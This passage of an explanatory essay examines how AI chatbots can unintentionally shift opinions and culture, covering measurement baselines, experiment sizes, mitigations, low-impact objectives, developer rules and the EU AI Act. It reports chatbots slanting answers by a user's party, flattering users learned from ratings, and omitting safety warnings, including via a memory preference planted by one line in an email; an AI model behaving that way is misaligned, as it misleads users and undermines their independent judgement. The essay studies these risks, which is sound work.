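The first is that new technology has usually made people better off, even though critics predicted that both print and television would ruin culture. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people remained indispensable after every earlier technology. Printers still needed authors and readers, and states still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. In their view, institutions served human interests largely because of this dependence, so past success is weak evidence about a world where that dependence has ended. This is a good reply if AI replaces people in nearly all of these roles, but the historical record remains relevant if it replaces them in only some.

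People might also notice a cultural change and stop it. Speakers and a developer reversed the spread of "delve" within about two years, but that was a relatively easy case because the word was conspicuous and nobody's income depended on it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies develop "cultural antibodies", as they slowly did against spam and online radicalization, but they worry that AI could produce new variants faster than people learn to resist them. They also expect the pressures in different areas to reinforce one another. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money on changing public opinion and the law, which makes it harder for voters to protect their jobs.

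Another objection is that companies want human customers, so culture will have to keep pleasing people. Kulveit and colleagues answer that culture can please people without benefiting them. An AI that tests thousands of versions of a story to see which ones hold readers could find one that is both appealing and harmful. They also expect people to have less buying power as AI takes over paid work. This second answer depends on their economic forecast, and a government could prevent much of the loss of buying power by redistributing the profits.

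Because culture shapes what people want, it is also hard to say what a culture "misaligned" with human interests would be. Many past societies would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Kulveit and colleagues concede this but hold that we can still compare how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. That comparison works for a custom that leaves people hungry or ill, but it gives less guidance about a generation that prefers AI companions to human friends and reports being happy with them.

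The evidence is the weakest part of the case. The changes measured so far are greater use of a few dozen AI-favoured words in speech, more uniform essays among people who accepted AI suggestions, and a chatbot character that companies can suppress. None of them shows culture escaping human influence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns what would happen if AI displaced people across society, and current data can test only its early steps.

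They warn that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the outcome. Building systems without goals would not be enough either, because something else can still select among their outputs, as the drug company's scaffold did with its letters. If later models train on whatever sold best, more and more of the culture they learn from will be text selected in this way.

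## Measuring and limiting unintended influence

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot is slowly changing people's opinions first has to decide what to compare those opinions with. That choice can change both the size and the direction of the measured effect.

### Influence compared with what?

Suppose five groups of people rate how justified the dockworkers' strike was, from 0 to 100. Four of the groups first read something about it. The figures are invented.

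| What the group read first | Average rating | Chatbot's influence by this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | +5 |
| Web search results | 56 | −1 |
| An encyclopedia article | 53 | +2 |
| Another chatbot's answer | 55 | 0 |
| The chatbot's answer | 55 | |

All four measurements of the chatbot's influence are correct. A developer deciding whether the chatbot should discuss strikes at all needs to know what people would do without an answer, and many would search the web. Someone choosing between two chatbots should compare them, but that comparison can't reveal a slant they share.

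In real experiments, too, the measured influence depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, the chatbot that argued for immigration did no better than a video of a human advocate. Compared with a placebo, however, it moved people by 0.363 scale points, and the difference was 0.206 points five weeks later.

Search engines are a changing baseline for comparison because many now put an AI summary above their results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested such summaries on 2,004 American adults, using mock results about raw milk, water fluoridation and other disputed health topics. Each topic had four results emphasizing benefits, four emphasizing harms and four neutral ones. The summaries influenced attitudes even though they contained no information beyond the results below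 them. Ordinary search isn't neutral either, and *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) reports political bias in both.

Whether AI makes search more uniform depends on what researchers measure. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results and found that, in every category of information, AI answers were less varied than traditional results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed an experiment in which The Washington Post showed some readers an AI answer above its usual search results. Those answers made readers' collective attention more diverse. The two findings are compatible, since similar answers can still send readers to a wider range of articles. The Post's system also searched only the newspaper's own journalism, whereas the other study covered the open web.

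A chatbot can also inform people better than the source it replaces. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or an ordinary digital version of the guide. Voters given the chatbot were better at answering in-depth questions about the 2024 referendums. Comparing them with voters given no information would not have shown whether the chatbot or the guide helped.

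None of these baselines shows whether a change of opinion is good. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard based on deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six chatbots, either about policy proposals from earlier polls or, in the control group, about travel. Across the 65 proposals, average opinions after the policy conversations tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. The travel conversations showed no such pattern.

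This is encouraging, but the resemblance is only partial. Deliberation reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the chatbots left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that a chatbot could reach the same opinions in a different way, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

### A randomised comparison over weeks

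The most direct way to measure a chatbot's influence is to ask people for their opinions, randomly assign them to the chatbot or the chosen baseline, and ask again after several weeks of use. Another survey some weeks later shows how much of any difference between the groups remains. This experiment estimates how much one version of a firm's product influenced people, while Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's performative power concerns how much the firm could influence them.

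*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, which assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved political opinions towards more conservative positions. Earlier experiments that switched the algorithm off on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. The results may differ because the platforms do, or because removing an influence doesn't undo what it has already done. An experiment that takes a chatbot away from its regular users could therefore miss influence that giving it to new users would reveal.

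The main difficulty is the number of people such an experiment needs. Consider the shift of 0.034 standard deviations that was too small to notice in one person but could add up across a million. With n people in each group, chance alone gives the difference between the groups' averages a standard error of √(2/n), in standard deviations of opinion. By the usual 5 per cent standard, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80 per cent of experiments to pass that mark, the true difference must be about 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in all. Each group therefore needs

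n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.034² ≈ 13,600 people.

Researchers need fewer people if they account for each person's earlier answers. If those answers explain three quarters of the variation in later answers, researchers can subtract each person's predicted answer from their actual one, which leaves only a quarter of the variation as noise. They then need a quarter as many people, or about 3,400 per group.

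Those are the numbers of people who must finish the experiment. In the immigration experiment, 3,412 of 5,198 participants completed the survey five weeks later. At that rate, a study would need to start with about 5,200 people per group to finish with 3,400. Participants may also ignore their assignment. If 30 per cent of the comparison group used a similar chatbot at home, the measured difference would shrink to 70 per cent of its true size, and the study would need about twice as many people.

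Existing trials are much smaller. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found no main effects of the assigned type of chatbot or conversation. Even with everyone split into just two groups, a trial of this size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more, unless it adjusted for participants' earlier answers. That threshold is five times the shift in question. The trial was designed to study psychological and social well-being, so its size is not a flaw, but a similar trial of political opinions would probably miss a small slant.

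Companies have an advantage here because they don't need to recruit anyone. The Post's experiment covered 37,561 readers, 10,922 of whom got the AI answers. Groups of that size could reveal a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. But a company's records show only what people clicked, so it would still have to ask them what they thought.

### Why slow drift is hard to notice

Suppose a chatbot moves its users' opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a month. An experiment with 1,000 people per group, adjusting well for their earlier answers, could reliably detect a total shift of about 0.06 standard deviations. The experiment would have to run for more than six months, with people staying in their assigned groups throughout. To detect one month's shift, it would need about 39,000 people per group.

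Over a longer period, the comparison group stops being a fair baseline. Its members read articles the chatbot helped to write and talk to people who use it, so their opinions may drift too. The experiment then measures only the difference between the effects of direct and indirect exposure, which is zero if everyone's opinions have moved equally.

The chatbot may also change while the experiment runs. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes another study that questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. The chatbots' answers drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged. An average over those weeks would mix the effects of several versions.

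Tracking the answers themselves takes far fewer people. The Princeton audit detected a shift of 0.10 standard deviations in ChatGPT's answers with 160 users. A company could ask every new version the same questions and keep the old versions for comparison. This would give early warning of a growing slant, but it wouldn't measure how much readers' opinions had changed.

### Changing the answers

Designers can try to reduce a slant without waiting for such an experiment, for example by having the AI present several views. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed an issue with a chatbot. With a balanced chatbot, 31 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 59 per cent when the chatbot always disagreed with them and 33 per cent when it always agreed. The difference between the balanced and the opposing chatbot was statistically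 significant, but each group had fewer than 30 people. Keeping an opinion is also not necessarily better than changing it, since some of those who changed their minds may have heard a good argument. Presenting several views also makes answers longer and can make a weak case look stronger than it is.

Citing sources lets readers check an answer, though few may do so. *The Rise of AI Search* reports that when Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a traditional result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when it didn't. It also cites a large experiment in which links and references significantly increased trust in AI answers, even when the references were wrong or invented. Citations can therefore give a bad answer more influence over readers who don't follow the links. Citations help most when someone else, such as a newspaper or regulator, routinely checks them.

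Stating uncertainty can make people rely less on answers that rest on weak evidence. Suppose the hospital buyer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the drug works, and the system answers 70 per cent. If she gives both figures equal weight, she arrives at 55 per cent. If the system adds that its figure rests on two small trials, she might give it a quarter of the weight of her own and arrive at 46 per cent. But a chatbot that attaches the same caveat to every answer gives her no reason to treat this one differently. The system also can't warn her about the unpublished trials unless it has some sign that they exist.

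Developers might instead warn people about the AI itself. Warnings failed to protect people from slanted writing suggestions, but they have worked better in conversations with an AI that is trying to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the conversation offered some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect by about 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling it only as an AI made no detectable difference.

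An AI that doesn't steer has no persuasive intent to disclose, so its developer could truthfully use only the label that had no effect. The developer could still disclose a known slant, but distrust makes people resist good information as well as bad. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the AI's task was to correct political misconceptions. The strongest message about its bias made it 28 per cent less persuasive, so people kept more of their misconceptions.

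LawZero's guardrail declines to answer when an answer looks dangerous, which keeps the answer's content from reaching the user. But a chatbot often declines only part of a request. Before the midterms, ChatGPT almost never told people whom to vote for, but CITP Blog reports that when its memory was on, its answers to Democratic users who asked for voting advice still moved 0.24 standard deviations towards the Democrats. Across all questions, the share of answers to Democratic users that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56 to 48 per cent with memory on. Even when ChatGPT refused to recommend a candidate, the emphasis and the order of names in its answers could still influence people.

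### Keeping several models in use

Instead of changing each answer, a government or a large organisation could make sure that people use several differently built models. This helps only as far as the models' slants differ. Suppose k models have slants of typical size s, with a correlation of r between any two, and each has an equal share of users. The typical size of the average slant is then

s × √(r + (1 − r)/k).

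With six models and no correlation, this is 0.41s. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.91s, so using six models instead of one removes less than a tenth of the slant.

The six models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment came from six companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, but had similar effects on opinions. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant differences between the models on any of the 12 topics. However, if the groups were equally large, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. A simple comparison would reliably detect a difference between two models only if it was at least roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The experiment rules out very large differences, but smaller ones could still cancel out across a country.

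Buying models from several companies may not be enough to limit unintended influence if the companies train on much the same text. Training the models on different sources would probably help more, but it costs more and could make some of them less accurate. People would also have to use more than one of the models, or at least not all choose the same one.

### Low-impact objectives

A more radical idea is to make an AI limit its own influence. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the objective

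U = u − μR,

where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts against it. They had powerful agents in mind. An AI told to filter spam might otherwise shut down the internet.

Their usual baseline is a world in which the AI was never switched on. Everything affects the position of atoms to some degree, so R has to count only changes that matter. One version describes the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It compares how probable each combination of values is with the AI on and with it off, and R is the largest difference. The AI could hardly take over the world without changing many of these facts.

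Armstrong and Levinstein's notion of low impact disregards unpredictable effects. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day, and the voter's changed mood decides a very close election. The effect is large, but the AI still has a low impact because nobody could have foreseen the effect's direction. A slant in an AI's outputs that reliably moved a million voters the same way would count toward its impact.

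The value of μ is hard to choose. Suppose an advisor can do one of three things:

| Action | Success, u | Impact, R |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Give one hospital a useful answer | 1 | 0.5 |
| Campaign for every hospital to follow its advice | 3 | 1.2 |

Silence scores best when μ is above 2.5, and the campaign scores best when it is below 2.5. No value of μ makes the advisor choose the useful answer. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that turning μ down gradually could produce this kind of jump from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They add that in some cases no setting may be safe, because even the news that the AI had acted could have a large effect.

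Tuning alone does not solve the problem for an advisor, because advice with no impact would leave the hospital buyer's order unchanged and so be useless to her.

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exempt the message. They compare the world in which the AI sent a message with one in which a random device happened to send the same message. The effects of reading the message cancel out because they occur in both worlds, so R measures only what the AI does by other routes, such as escaping from its computer. They say that this doesn't make the message safe. R leaves out the influence that an AI still has when it only answers questions.

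They also suggest exempting only a specified good result from the limit on impact. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and its owners announce a year later whether that stock beat all the others. The AI must keep its impact low compared with a world in which a random choice turned out equally well. This lets it make the good result more likely without permitting other large effects. The method works when people can define success in advance, but someone who asks for an explanation of a strike has no comparable result to announce.

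An AI with this kind of objective still steers, like the recommender that was penalized for shifting users' tastes. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed later proposals and concluded that low impact was still hard to define formally.

### What silence does

Low-impact objectives treat doing nothing as the safe choice, but what an AI leaves out can hurt people. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gives the example of a user with a generator and an attached garage who asks where to put the generator out of the rain. The assistant answers, "Under an eave or awning." It omits the warning about carbon monoxide because the user once asked it to keep things brief, and the user can't tell that anything is missing.

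The user chose brevity, but probably with other questions in mind. An assistant that stores the preference may keep leaving out warnings for months. Someone else can also plant the preference. If an assistant saves notes from the documents it reads, one line in an email may be enough to make it leave out warnings later.

*Remembered as Brief* tests assistants against the rule that a model which shortens an answer should say so. A note like "I've left out the safety advice" is short and lets the user ask for more, but in this case the advice itself would have been nearly as short. The rule also can't cover every omission, because a complete list would be longer than the answer. Somebody still has to decide which omissions matter.

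### What developers promise

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules about their models' influence. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

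The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that the assistant must never try to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. They list ways an assistant might do this, including selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics. "Steer" means nearly the same thing here as in the rest of this discussion, since it requires an aim, so a model could follow this rule perfectly and still have a latent bias. Anthropic's rule covers more, because a model without an agenda could still break it by making its users less independent.

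Published tests examine chatbots' answers, so they can show a slant but not whether there is an agenda behind it. In The Washington Post's test of June 2026, ChatGPT, which leaned furthest left, presented both sides in 17 per cent of its answers, compared with 57 per cent for Claude and 27 per cent for Grok, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), a Hungarian report on the test, explains that the Post asked just over two dozen questions, requested 30-word answers and had journalists rate them. Thirty words leave little room for a second view, so longer answers might be more balanced.

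*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested whether six current models changed their answers when their memory recorded the user's party. With a Republican user, partisan balance shifted by 0.243 on the study's scale for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.127 for GPT-6 Astra. The shifts for GPT-6 Luna and three Claude models were not statistically significant after correction for testing six models. With a Democratic user, most of the shifts were smaller, and GPT-6.1 Sol's was zero. Personalization can thus change a model's slant even when its developer has forbidden it to have an agenda.

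It is harder to test whether Claude protects its users' independence. Sharma and colleagues' count of potentially disempowering conversations comes closest, but it has no comparison group.

### What the EU's ban covers

Developers can rewrite their own rules, whereas the European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems. A system falls under the ban if all of these conditions hold:

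- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" matter for an AI without goals because a regulator does not have to show that anyone aimed to distort behaviour. The Act's introductory recitals add that no one has to have intended the harm. But the first condition must still be met, and purpose remains relevant there because that condition includes the word "purposefully".

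The drug company's letter about the dying patient is the easiest of the earlier cases to bring under the ban, because a system selected it to get the buyer to place an order. A regulator would still have to show that the emotional opening was manipulative, that it appreciably impaired the buyer's judgement and that significant harm was likely. A chatbot that learned flattery from users' ratings is harder to classify. Its training selected for approval, but it is debatable whether that makes the flattery a purposefully manipulative technique.

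The Act's ban doesn't cover an honest answer based on incomplete evidence. If the system tells the buyer 70 per cent because journals never published the failed trials, it may strongly affect her decision and seriously harm patients, but it has used no manipulative technique. The same is true of an accurate summary of a strike that mentions the hospital before the pay cut. The ban is also poorly suited to small effects spread across many people. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations hardly impairs anyone's ability to decide, even if it changes an election.

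When a banned technique is present, a regulator has to show what people would otherwise have decided, so the choice of baseline becomes a legal question. For example, a system's flattery might have caused a purchase if the baseline is a buyer who asked nobody for advice, but it might have changed nothing if the baseline is a buyer who heard the same flattery from a salesman.
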